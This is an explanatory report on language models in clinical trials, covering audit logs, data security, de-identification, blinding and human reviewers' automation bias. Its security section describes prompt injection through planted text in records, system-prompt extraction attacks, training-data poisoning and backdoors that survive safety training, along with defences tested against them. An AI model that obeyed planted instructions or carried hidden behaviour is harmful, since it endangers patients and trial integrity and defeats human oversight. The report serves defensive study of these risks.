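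Auditors also count some correct answers as errors because the model's reason is wrong. A skin cancer model might give the right diagnosis because it has learned to detect the ink that surgeons use to mark suspicious spots, and it could then fail on unmarked skin. Similarly, a prescreening model might rightly exclude a patient who is too old for the trial, but give dialysis as the reason when she has never had it. The same mistake could exclude an eligible patient with a similar note.

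### Why did the model exclude this patient?

Sometimes an inspector wants to know about one patient. Imagine that an inspector asks a hospital why its model excluded a 71-year-old woman from a heart failure trial eight months ago. She never entered the trial, so the usual trial records won't mention her. The hospital can answer only if it logged the patients its model rejected, and it needs several kinds of record:

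| Record | What the inspector can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which system gave the answer, and which test results apply to it |
| Prompt and protocol version | Whether the model was applying the criteria in force that day |
| Settings for randomness and document search | How much the answers could vary, and how much of the chart the model received |
| Source record as it then stood, with the passages the search fetched | What information was available, before any later corrections |
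| Full output | The answer, and the criterion given as the reason |
| Reviewer's name and action | Whether anyone checked the answer or changed it |
| Time of each step | The order of events, and how long the review took |

The output attributes the exclusion to a heart attack within the past six months, but according to the notes from that day, the heart attack happened eleven months earlier, so the exclusion was wrong. The saved passages show whether the search left out the date or the model misread it. The log also shows that a nurse confirmed the exclusion four seconds after opening it, which is too little time to read a chart, though she may have known the patient.

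The source record is probably the hardest item to preserve, because doctors correct notes and laboratory results arrive late. If the model took a wrong date from the original note and someone has since corrected the note, an inspector who looks only at the current chart will blame the model for a doctor's mistake.

### Designing the audit trail

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), describes how to build such records. Software adds an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as a new model version going live, a change to the prompt or an answer from the model. People add entries for their own decisions, such as approving a model for use or waiving a required test, and record the reason and any conditions.

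Every entry includes an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and codes for the model, dataset and deployment. An auditor can use these codes to find every event recorded for one model in a given month. Those events would show, for instance, whether someone approved a new prompt before it went live.

To make tampering visible, each entry also includes a hash, a short code that software computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits the woman's entry to show that she declined to take part, its contents no longer match its hash. If they replace that hash too, the next entry's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from the old one. An auditor can recompute all the hashes in order and find the first mismatch.

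But someone who controls the entire log could edit an entry and recompute all the hashes after it, or delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain whose hashes still match. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside time-stamping services for stronger protection, but these can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

Privacy is another difficulty. The demonstration software records hashes of what the model received and produced, along with an optional short preview that can stay hidden. This protects patients, but it would not be enough to answer the inspector's question, because a hash can confirm that a saved copy of the output is genuine but can't be turned back into text. The hospital also has to store the full output and the notes, with stricter limits on access. Many of those notes will concern people who never joined the trial.

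Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a tool that drafts clinic notes. They acknowledge that a log can establish the order of events but not that one event caused another. In the clinic case, patients' follow-up appointments were delayed. The log would show which version was in use and what had changed, but someone would still have to review the charts.

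### When the supplier has withdrawn the model

A supplier may withdraw a model within eight months, but the log still records the model's input, its output and who accepted that output. Staff can also reread the charts of other patients the model excluded for a recent heart attack and count how many of those exclusions were wrong.

Nobody can run the woman's chart through the model again, and running it through a newer model would only test the newer one. The log contains a single answer, which would look the same whether the model excluded her every time or on one run in five, so the inspector can't tell a consistent error from a chance one. The inspector also can't find out whether the model would have accepted her if the doctor had written the date differently, or if she had been a man with the same history.

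An explanation saved with the answer may not help much either, because the same model generated it and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The hospital can collect some of this evidence while the model is still available. It can run a sample of cases several times, store all the answers, and keep the results of paired tests for each version. It can also ask the supplier for notice before a withdrawal, to allow time for a last round of tests. If the hospital instead runs an open model on its own computers, like the one in the San Antonio study, it can keep a copy of the model, along with the prompt, settings and search software needed to rerun a case.

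### Right diagnosis, unsafe decisions along the way

An auditor with a complete log may still check only the final answers. For example, a model that monitors a trial participant's laboratory results might advise on day two that he keep taking the drug despite worrying results, then correctly report on day nine that the drug has injured his liver. An auditor who compares only the day-nine report with the experts' verdict would give the model a perfect score despite its earlier advice.

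Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, measured how often this happens in simulated hospital care. They replayed 300 cases from three sets in stages. At each stage, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatments and whether to send the patient home. At the last stage, it also gave a final diagnosis. Seven systems worked on the set from a Chinese teaching hospital, and four on the other two.

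A language model rated every decision for the harm it could do. Clinicians then rated all the decisions in a sample of 300 complete runs, where a run is one system working through one case. Three clinicians rated each decision, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The published rates rest on the clinicians' ratings:

| Cases | Runs with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially harmful decision | 95% confidence interval |
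|---|---|---|
| 96 cardiology patients, China | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% |
| 96 cardiology patients, US | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% |
| 108 teaching cases, several specialties | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% |

On the Chinese cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision, meaning one that risked moderate or severe harm if staff had followed the advice. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. Auditors can easily overlook omissions like this because the output contains no false statement.

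No patient received the advice, so the study's results don't measure actual harm. They also don't show whether doctors would have done better. Clinicians disagree about what counts as harmful. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors, their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the senior physicians who settled disagreements are among the paper's authors, so a repeat with outside physicians would be more convincing.

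An auditor could not leave the rating to a language model alone. The model in the study rated 50.0% of decisions potentially harmful, while the clinicians rated 23.5% that way. The rules for the US records prohibited sending them to commercial model services, so on those cases the researchers could test only systems they ran themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes the systems hospitals are most likely to buy the hardest to examine on such data.

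The second part of the study is relevant to what happens after an audit finds a fault. The researchers took 150 runs, stopped each at its first error, and tried different kinds of feedback. Telling the system only that its decision had been rejected fixed the error 24.8% of the time, while explaining what was wrong, what to do instead and why fixed it 73.6% of the time. But within two stages of the detailed feedback, the system made a new, unrelated and potentially harmful decision in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. Detailed feedback fixed the error without a new danger following in only 39.6% of cases.

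One possible reason is that a correction can go out of date within days, as new test results arrive, but the system may keep following it. An auditor who checks only that the original fault is gone could close the case too early.

These results matter most for systems that make a series of decisions about the same person, such as those used for safety monitoring. Prescreening usually gives one answer per patient, so it has fewer steps to audit.

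### Do audits lead to fewer errors?

The Epic model is a fairly good argument for audits. Outsiders published its faults, and the supplier's revised version addressed some of them. The revised version did better at all four health systems in the 2026 study, but that study was not designed to measure whether it saves lives. The order of events also doesn't prove that the outside tests prompted the revision. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

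There is less evidence about audits of language models in trials. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future field experiments to test whether the availability of audits changes people's behaviour. To show that audits reduce errors in trials, researchers would need to compare audited models with unaudited ones.

A sponsor with 40 sites could make such a comparison within a single trial by choosing 20 sites at random for audits. Each month, an outside team would reread some of the charts that the models at those sites had rejected and report any mistakes. At the end, reviewers who didn't know which sites had been audited would reread a fresh sample of rejected charts from all 40. Counting only the errors already on file would make the audited sites look worse because someone had looked for errors there. At 300 charts per site and ten minutes per chart, the final count would take 2,000 hours,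 or about a year's work for one person.

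## Which security controls protect trial data and the model?

Security controls limit where copies of patients' notes go, who can open them, and what an outsider can achieve by tampering with the text the model reads. Running the model on the notes, often on a supplier's computers, usually creates copies. An audit log detailed enough to show why the model excluded a patient also contains a copy of that patient's notes.

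### From the hospital record to the model and back

Suppose a hospital uses a supplier's model to prescreen a woman for a heart failure trial. Hospital software collects her notes, removes her name and other identifiers, and sends the rest to the supplier with the trial's criteria. The model may also search a library of trial documents. Its answer goes back to the hospital, which stores it and shows it to a nurse. If the system includes an agent, meaning a model that can operate other software, the agent may then update the recruitment list or draft an invitation.

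| Point on the path | What could go wrong | Control | Basis for the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software collects the notes | It sends more than the task needs | A fixed list of fields for each task | General security practice |
| The notes leave the hospital | They include names and record numbers | Removing identifiers, or running the model inside the hospital | Tests on medical text, for removal |
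| The supplier processes the prompt | It keeps the prompt or trains a model on it | A contract on retention and training | General security practice |
| The system remembers earlier cases | One patient's details appear in another's output | A new session for each patient; access by role | General security practice |
| The model searches trial documents | It reveals who receives which treatment | Keeping the allocation list in a separate system | General security practice |
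| The model reads a letter or guideline | Hidden text changes its answer | Checking the text; limiting what the answer can trigger | Tests on medical text, for some checks |
| The hospital obtains a model or reference library | It contains false medical claims | Checks of origin; screening of the output | Tests on medical text, for screening |
| An agent acts on the answer | It sends data out or alters a record | Few permissions; human approval | General security practice |

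Controls from general computer security can work as well in clinical trials as they do elsewhere. For example, if the model's account can't open a file, the model can't reveal what is in it. But some controls depend on judging text correctly, such as recognising a surname or a false claim about a drug. Those controls need to be tested on clinic notes because the notes are full of abbreviations and misspellings.

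*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends many of these controls for health systems, but it is a viewpoint and reports no measurements of its own.

Sending the model fewer fields is probably the cheapest control. To save money, RECTIFIER searched each patient's chart and gave GPT-4 short passages instead of the whole chart, which also kept much of the patient's history out of the prompt.

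Goh and colleagues suggest that patient-facing chatbots keep a separate memory for each logged-in user, so that one patient's details don't appear in another's output. Prescreening systems should also start a new session for each patient, because one nurse may work through hundreds of patients under the same login.

With role-based access, the search software checks what a user is allowed to see before it fetches anything. Telling the model to keep something secret is much less reliable. Goh and colleagues cite a study of ten models in which an attack spread over several messages raised the average success rate for extracting hidden instructions from 17.7% to 86.2%. Passwords and patient data therefore don't belong in those instructions.

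These controls don't help if staff bypass the approved system. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns about clinicians pasting patient information into consumer chatbots. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine*, a summary of a 2026 review in *Nature*, reports that this "shadow use" is already happening, often without official safeguards. A ban will probably work better if the hospital also provides an approved tool that is about as convenient.

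### How many identifiers do removal tools miss?

US privacy rules list 18 categories of identifier, including names, dates and record numbers, that a hospital can remove before sharing notes for research. Researchers test a removal tool by comparing its output with notes in which people have marked the identifiers. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* explains that recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of identifiers the tool removes, and precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers.

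Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, compared nine tools on 3,650 records from a group of UK hospitals. These are some of their results, with the agreement between two clinicians for comparison:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft Azure's removal service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
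| AnonCAT, adapted to the hospitals | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, given five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

High recall is easy to achieve and has little value by itself. Llama 3 8B, a small model that a hospital can run itself, has the best recall in the table, but for every identifier it removed, it also removed about 12 harmless words. Some of those were diagnoses and symptoms, which a prescreening model needs. Another small model, Gemma 7B, invented medical history and treatment recommendations.

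Removing text from notes can also cause errors later. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries from emergency notes and sometimes made up details to fill in redacted text, in one case a headache. A prescreening test should therefore use notes that the removal tool has already processed.

Performance varies a lot between kinds of notes. GPT-4's combined score for recall and precision was 0.949 on general pathology reports but 0.672 on reports of bone and joint X-rays. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case in which a model trained on one set of notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while older tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%.

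Adapting a tool to local notes can help, but it can also cause new errors. Before Kuo and colleagues adapted AnonCAT, it found only 23.6% of phone numbers, because it didn't recognise the hospitals' internal extensions. Afterwards it found 98.7%, but its recall for names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%, a drop that a hospital would have missed if it had retested only phone numbers.

Small models can deidentify patient data well if they are trained to do it. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* tested a trained version of Mistral 7B on 3,000 emergency department notes. Counted by note, its recall was 93.3% for all identifiers and 99.2% for names. Four notes still contained a name, one of them the patient's.

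Of the 6,901 name words in the UK records, 6,870 belonged to health professionals and only 31 to patients, so a tool's overall score shows very little about how well it protects patients' names. Even if a tool removed all 31, its true miss rate for patients' names could be as high as about 9% because the sample is so small, as with a prescreening model that misses nobody in a small test.

### What the leftover identifiers mean for contracts and access

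Suppose that a tool finds 99% of identifiers, better than the clinicians in the UK study, and a hospital sends 10,000 notes with five identifiers each:

10,000 × 5 × 0.01 = 500 identifiers remain.

If the misses are independent, about 490 notes still contain at least one identifier. At 95% recall, 2,500 identifiers remain, in about 2,260 notes. But the misses may cluster. If one clinic puts the patient's name in an unusual place, the tool may miss it in every letter from that clinic.

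A patient can also remain identifiable after a tool removes every name and number. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives the example of a children's cancer hospital, where the name of a specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child. Removing these details is a problem for trials because eligibility often depends on the diagnosis and on dates. Shifting all of a patient's dates, including the screening date, by the same random number of days partly solves this, because the model can still work out whether a heart attack happened within the past six months. A rare diagnosis can't be altered in a similar way if the trial is about that disease.

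The hospital should treat the processed notes as patient data. Its contract should say how soon the supplier must delete prompts and outputs, limit which of its employees can read them, and require it to report any breach quickly. The contract should also forbid the supplier from training models on this text or trying to identify anyone in it. In the US, such terms usually go in a business associate agreement, the standard contract with companies that handle patient information. The hospital can keep its own audit log, so the supplier doesn't need a second one full of clinical text.

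A hospital researcher who receives 10,000 "anonymous" notes on a laptop still has about 500 identifiers there. It would be safer to let the researcher work on them in a controlled system that records who opened each note.

Contracts offer limited protection because a hospital usually can't check whether a supplier has deleted data, and a small site may have little say over the terms. *Large language models for clinical trials in the Global South* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a hypothetical site that translates patient data with a free online model. The standard terms let the provider train on whatever users upload, and the country has no data protection law. A large sponsor could negotiate one set of terms for all its sites.

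### Keeping treatment allocation out of reach

In a blinded trial, a leak can damage the results even if no patient's name gets out, because a doctor who learns that a patient is on placebo may record symptoms differently.

The main control is to keep the allocation list in a separate system that the model's account can't open. The pharmacists and statisticians who need the list should have their own tools and document library. If they share an assistant with blinded staff, a question about drug supplies could bring up a dispensing record that names the treatment. Doctors who need to know a patient's treatment in an emergency should use the trial's existing unblinding procedure rather than ask the model.

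Even when the list of treatment assignments is locked away, patients' notes can contain clues to their treatment, such as a laboratory result that shows the drug's level in the blood or a nurse's comment about a typical side effect. After removing these clues for adjudication, staff can test whether this worked by asking a person or another model to guess each patient's treatment. With 100 patients divided equally between two arms, random guessing will usually be right for 40 to 60 patients. If the guesser gets 75 right, the files still reveal the treatment.

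Whoever guesses the treatment allocations from the files should be separate from the people running the trial, and only an unblinded statistician should keep the guesses. Some clues to allocation will always remain, because the trial has to record the drug's effects. Kuo and colleagues' tests of identifier removal did not cover allocation, so a high score on them is not evidence that the files are blinded.

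### Defences against misleading text

Prompt injection is text in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Researchers also use the term for planted text that persuades the model without giving it an order. A prescreening model reads referral letters, copied notes and outside guidelines, any of which could contain such text. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that prompt injection succeeded against commercial models in 102 of 108 simulated conversations.

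In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) report the most detailed test of defences on medical text. They added misleading text to 591 medical exam questions and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Their main system, MDAgents, can have several copies of a model discuss a case like a team of doctors. Discussion gave no consistent protection, because every copy read the same planted text.

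The table gives the results for MDAgents running on two models, Qwen and Llama. The last two columns show how much each defence impairs the system when there is no attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed, Qwen | Attacks that succeed, Llama | Normal accuracy, Qwen | Normal accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| Markers showing where the record starts and ends | 27.8% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 80.2% |
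| A warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% | 90.5% | 78.8% |
| PromptGuard 2, which flags suspicious records | 18.7% | 36.3% | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text | 15.0% | 23.9% | 90.7% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist | not tested | 54.7% | not tested | 61.9% |
| Sakib and colleagues' check | 3.7% | 7.4% | 89.0% | 81.2% |

Marking retrieved text as data made no useful difference here, although treating it as data rather than instructions is a common recommendation. Meta-SecAlign stopped few attacks and reduced normal accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. PromptGuard 2 did better, but the system gives no answer for records that PromptGuard 2 flags, so staff would have to read those charts during prescreening.

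Sakib and colleagues based their own defence on an odd result. When a model had followed the planted text, they showed it that text separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the text in 84–89% of those cases. The defence uses this in four steps:

1. A model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
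2. It checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, it checks every judgement against the findings alone.
4. It removes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

This takes extra model calls on every case, even when there is no attack. It also relies on the findings being genuine, so the hospital still has to control who can write to the record.

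The defence did less well when the misleading text was in retrieved documents and the model wrote free-text advice, which is closer to how a trial assistant works. The share of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%, depending on the system. The people who designed the defence also ran the tests, and the exam questions it was tested on are much shorter than a patient's chart. The percentages describe cases in which someone has already planted misleading text, and the study doesn't address how often that happens in real trial documents.

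The free-text cases came from *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a medical benchmark of 9,697 cases, about 1,200 of them with attacks. It rates how harmful each answer is as well as whether the attack worked. Lee and colleagues found that a lower rate of successful attacks did not always mean fewer severely harmful answers, so a hospital comparing defences should count those answers separately. The exact rates they report are less certain, because the language model that rated the answers often produced ratings in an unusable format, and they counted those cases as unsafe.

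A supplier's claim to have blocked every attack in a standard test is weak evidence if the test never changes, because attackers can adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents doing everyday tasks such as banking and shopping, not medical work. A filter that stopped every attack in a fixed test failed in more than a quarter of cases once the attacks changed in response to earlier results. Sakib and colleagues report that their defence stays effective against adaptive attacks, but outside teams have had little time to test it.

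The security tests in Zhou's framework can include planted text, and a hospital should keep updating them for the same reason.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Some misleading text will get through, so the hospital also has to limit the damage. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving software only the permissions its task requires. A prescreening agent needs to read certain parts of a chart and add a name to a list, so it gets no permission to send email, browse the web, edit the chart or open the allocation list. If planted text contains an instruction to send the chart to an outside address, the agent can't carry it out.

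The software around the model has to enforce these limits. An instruction in the prompt such as "never send email" is only more text for the model to interpret, whereas an account without an email function can't send any. In Ma and colleagues' tests, some of the defences that restricted an agent's actions kept working when the attacks adapted, but most of the ten defences either made the agent much less useful or left it insecure.

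They also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action open. A request such as "Check whether this patient had a heart attack in the past six months" gives planted text little opportunity to change the task, whereas "Read the new referral letters and do whatever they ask" lets whoever wrote the letters decide what the agent does. A trial can avoid much of this risk by giving its agents narrow tasks, although this also makes them less convenient.

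A person should approve any action that has an effect outside the system. Goh and colleagues give the example of an assistant that prepares changes to a patient's medication list but can't make them until a clinician agrees. In a trial, the same rule would cover messages to patients, safety reports to a regulator and changes to the trial database. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, the full text and any attachments. If it shows only the agent's summary, planted text that misled the agent may also have distorted the summary.

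If an agent requests approval 300 times a day, staff will soon stop reading the requests. The hospital can reduce the number by letting the agent take reversible actions inside the system, such as saving a draft, without approval.

### Corrupted training and reference material

Someone can also tamper with a model before the hospital obtains it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false material in a model's training text. Alber and colleagues, in a *Nature Medicine* paper of January 2025, simulated this by making medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. According to Artsi and colleagues' summary, harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. About 27% of the medical concepts in the training data came from unmoderated web sources.

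The team then built a screen that checks the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags claims that don't match. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. Its precision was 81.3%, so nearly one flag in five was a false alarm. That share will rise if false claims are rarer in everyday use.

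Such a screen is hard to use in trials because they often study something that isn't established yet. A correct statement about a new drug may be flagged because it has no match in the database. The screen would probably be more useful for checking what a model writes about older drugs, such as whether they are safe in pregnancy.

A hospital that downloads an open model can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Normal testing may not be enough to detect hidden behaviour in the model. Goh and colleagues describe research by Anthropic, an AI company, in which hidden behaviour that researchers had built into a model survived the usual safety training. They recommend tests designed to find such behaviour and a traceable record of who modified the model.

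For a trial, protecting the reference library may be more urgent than protecting the training data. The review of medical applications that warned about consumer chatbots also argues that, for tools that search documents, injected text is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. A hospital can't inspect everything a model learned from, but it can control a library of 200 trial documents by naming one person to approve additions, recording the source of each file, removing old protocol versions, and storing a hash of each approved file so that software can detect later changes.

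### Running the model locally or renting it

Many of these risks depend on where the model runs:

| | Model on the hospital's computers | Model hosted by a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Notes stay in the hospital, which has to secure them | Notes leave, and the contract has to protect them |
| Accuracy | Varies with the model's size and training | Access to the strongest general models |
| Upkeep | The hospital buys hardware, installs fixes and tests new versions | The supplier does most of this, but may change or withdraw a version |
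| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Lower once the hospital has its own copy | Higher, since prices, terms and access can change |

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* notes that data agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending notes to a hosted model. Where they do, the model has to run locally. This avoids the transfer, but it doesn't protect against planted text or a careless employee, and a hospital with a weak security team may protect the notes less well than a large supplier would.

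In the UK comparison, the hosted systems, Azure's service and GPT-4, were far more accurate than the small local language models, but those local models are now old and nobody had trained them for the task. The trained Mistral 7B did much better on its own hospital's notes, and *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* cites a study of eight local models on 250 clinical letters that reported about 99.2% of identifiers removed. These studies used different notes and counted errors differently, so their results don't show whether hosted or local systems are more accurate.

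Open models have also improved. In Sakib and colleagues' tests without attacks, Qwen3.8-27B answered 90.9% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model more than twice its size. A hospital can run either model on its own computers. Local models may therefore perform nearly as well as hosted ones on a particular trial's charts. The hospital can measure the difference by running both on the same reference set, if its rules allow.

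Some hospitals will want to combine a small local model that removes identifiers with a hosted model that processes the remaining text. This gives them access to a stronger model, but any identifiers the local model misses still go to the supplier.

This choice is hardest for poorer countries. Ahmed notes that relying on foreign platforms can leave a site with little control over its patients' data, while a large local model needs computing power and expertise that many sites lack. He suggests regional partnerships and smaller models that need less of both. Even if a foreign developer made the local model, the developer can't withdraw a copy the site already has.

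A sponsor could also offer to host one model for all its sites. This creates a new privacy problem for prescreening, because most of the people whose records the model reads have never heard of the trial or agreed to share their records with the sponsor. A university or health ministry that already handles patient data for several hospitals would often be a better host.

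## How well do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

Nearly every plan for using a language model in a clinical trial relies on people to check its work, such as a nurse who confirms an exclusion, a doctor who signs a safety report, or someone who approves the model's requests on a screen. These checks protect the trial only if the reviewer can tell when the model is wrong. In studies, reviewers have caught some errors, missed others, and changed some answers that were right.

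### Check everything, or only what looks risky?

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) advises clinicians to verify a model's output before they use it. In one of its invented cases, a resident has a model write a discharge summary, which lists a drug as continued when the hospital had stopped it. The resident, in a hurry, skims the summary and signs it. The patient's own doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient is readmitted to hospital.

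The best argument for checking every output is that nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. The false line about the drug was probably as fluent as the true lines around it. Duke Clinical Research Institute also classes summarising as a low-risk task, so a system that checked only riskier tasks might have let this summary through. Moëll and Sand Aronsson believe hallucinations can't be eliminated, and cite rates from 1–2% in tightly constrained note-taking to more than 60% on open-ended clinical cases.

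The main argument against requiring human review is that a rule doesn't give reviewers the time to do it properly. Participants in the Duke Clinical Research Institute's meeting agreed that human oversight is necessary but thought that reviewing every output was not feasible at scale. They suggested choosing which outputs a person reviews based on the task's risk or the model's uncertainty, and using other models as supervisors.

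In a study of trial staff described below, checking a model's reading of one clinic note took about four minutes. At that speed, one person would need 67 hours to check 1,000 notes, which is manageable for a trial, but about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of work, to check 100,000. A reviewer with less time can either glance at every output or read only some of them properly.

The two positions overlap. Moëll and Sand Aronsson also want hospitals to adjust their rules to the risk, and the Duke participants want rigorous validation of anything that affects an endpoint. The two sides differ mainly over ordinary clinical documents like the discharge summary.

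### Staff and AI on the same cancer charts

In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Parikh summarises a randomised trial of prescreening that he co-led. The researchers compared research staff alone, an AI tool alone, and staff using the tool. They measured accuracy as the share of items in a chart that each classified correctly, judged against answers fixed in advance. The trial involved two coordinators and 356 charts, according to Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg in *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*.

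| | Staff alone | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 76% |
| Accuracy on tumour biomarkers | 81% | 91% |
| Time per chart | About 37 minutes | About 37 minutes |

Winship Cancer Institute reports that the AI alone was less accurate than the staff, so people clearly improved accuracy. But about a quarter of the items were still wrong after both AI and human review.

The tool saved no time. Parikh thinks that staff spent their time checking the AI's answers instead of searching for facts, which may have protected them from trusting it too much. If so, carefully reviewing every output can take as long as doing the work by hand. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites what seems to be an earlier report from the same project, in which the work went substantially faster but accuracy only matched manual review. Neither result is a reliable basis for planning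 a site's staffing.

Staff with the tool also made two opposite kinds of mistake. They did worse than staff without the tool on criteria where the AI was badly wrong, such as ECOG performance status, a score for how well a patient copes with daily life. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Staff also sometimes doubted the AI when it was right and did worse than the AI alone, which Parikh calls confirmation bias.

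The trial involved only two coordinators at one cancer centre, so its results may reflect those two people as much as reviewers in general. Mendel.ai, which supplied the tool, paid for the study, though Winship says the company had no role in the design or analysis. The abstract of the interim results, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, describes the tool as natural language processing, a broader and older term, so the tool may work differently from a current language model.

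### What people do with bad advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by planting errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half the doctors got unaltered suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

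Doctors offered unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

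The training didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had received it. The trial also had no group working without a model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in another experiment, incorrect AI recommendations made 223 health professionals less accurate than they had been unaided.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

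| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed the cancer. On those 14, radiologists working without the AI had a sensitivity 32% higher than those using it. A safety reviewer may be in a similar position when a language model flags nothing in a participant's notes.

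Results from ordinary care are less alarming. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which machines had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on patients' heart tracings. Clinicians rejected the wrong reading in three quarters of cases, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a live randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. They could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

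### How far this applies to trial work

Errors should be easier to catch in data extraction than in these experiments, because a reviewer can check an extracted date against the source record, while a doctor diagnosing a written case has to rely much more on judgement. But errors are much rarer in a good trial system than in an experiment that plants them in half of the cases, and a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct outputs may not be very alert when checking the next one.

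Applying the doctors' 14-point loss to data extraction would therefore be a mistake. The results probably apply best to endpoint adjudication and to judging whether a drug caused a side effect, since both resemble diagnosis.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to real trial work, a randomised crossover study. Sixteen research coordinators and one research nurse read notes about patients on immunotherapy and recorded six kinds of side effect. The 20 notes were split into two sets, and each person read one set with the model's help and the other without it. For the assisted set, the model filled in its answers first and highlighted the passages it had relied on.

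| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 7.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Notes with all six current severity grades right | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Individual grades right | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Correct on whether the doctor blamed the immunotherapy | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Agreement between staff on current grades, in the two sets | 0.22 and 0.51 | 0.85 and 0.82 |

With the model's help, the staff worked faster and were somewhat more accurate, though the difference in individual grades could easily be due to chance. Agreement between them rose much more, to above 0.8 out of 1, so they nearly always gave the same grades. Yet about three in four notes still had at least one wrong grade, which means they must often have agreed on the same wrong answer.

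Gallifant and colleagues think the staff anchored on the model's suggestions. They acknowledge that this could be useful consistency or harmful complacency, and that their study can't distinguish the two. A sponsor that judged its reviewers by how often they agreed could easily mistake one for the other.

There is less evidence on checking extracted data. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a test with only two participants, who corrected data that a model had extracted from published studies.

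### Is the team better than the model alone?

Most of these studies compare people who have a model with people who don't. To find out whether human review helps, researchers also have to test the model without a reviewer.

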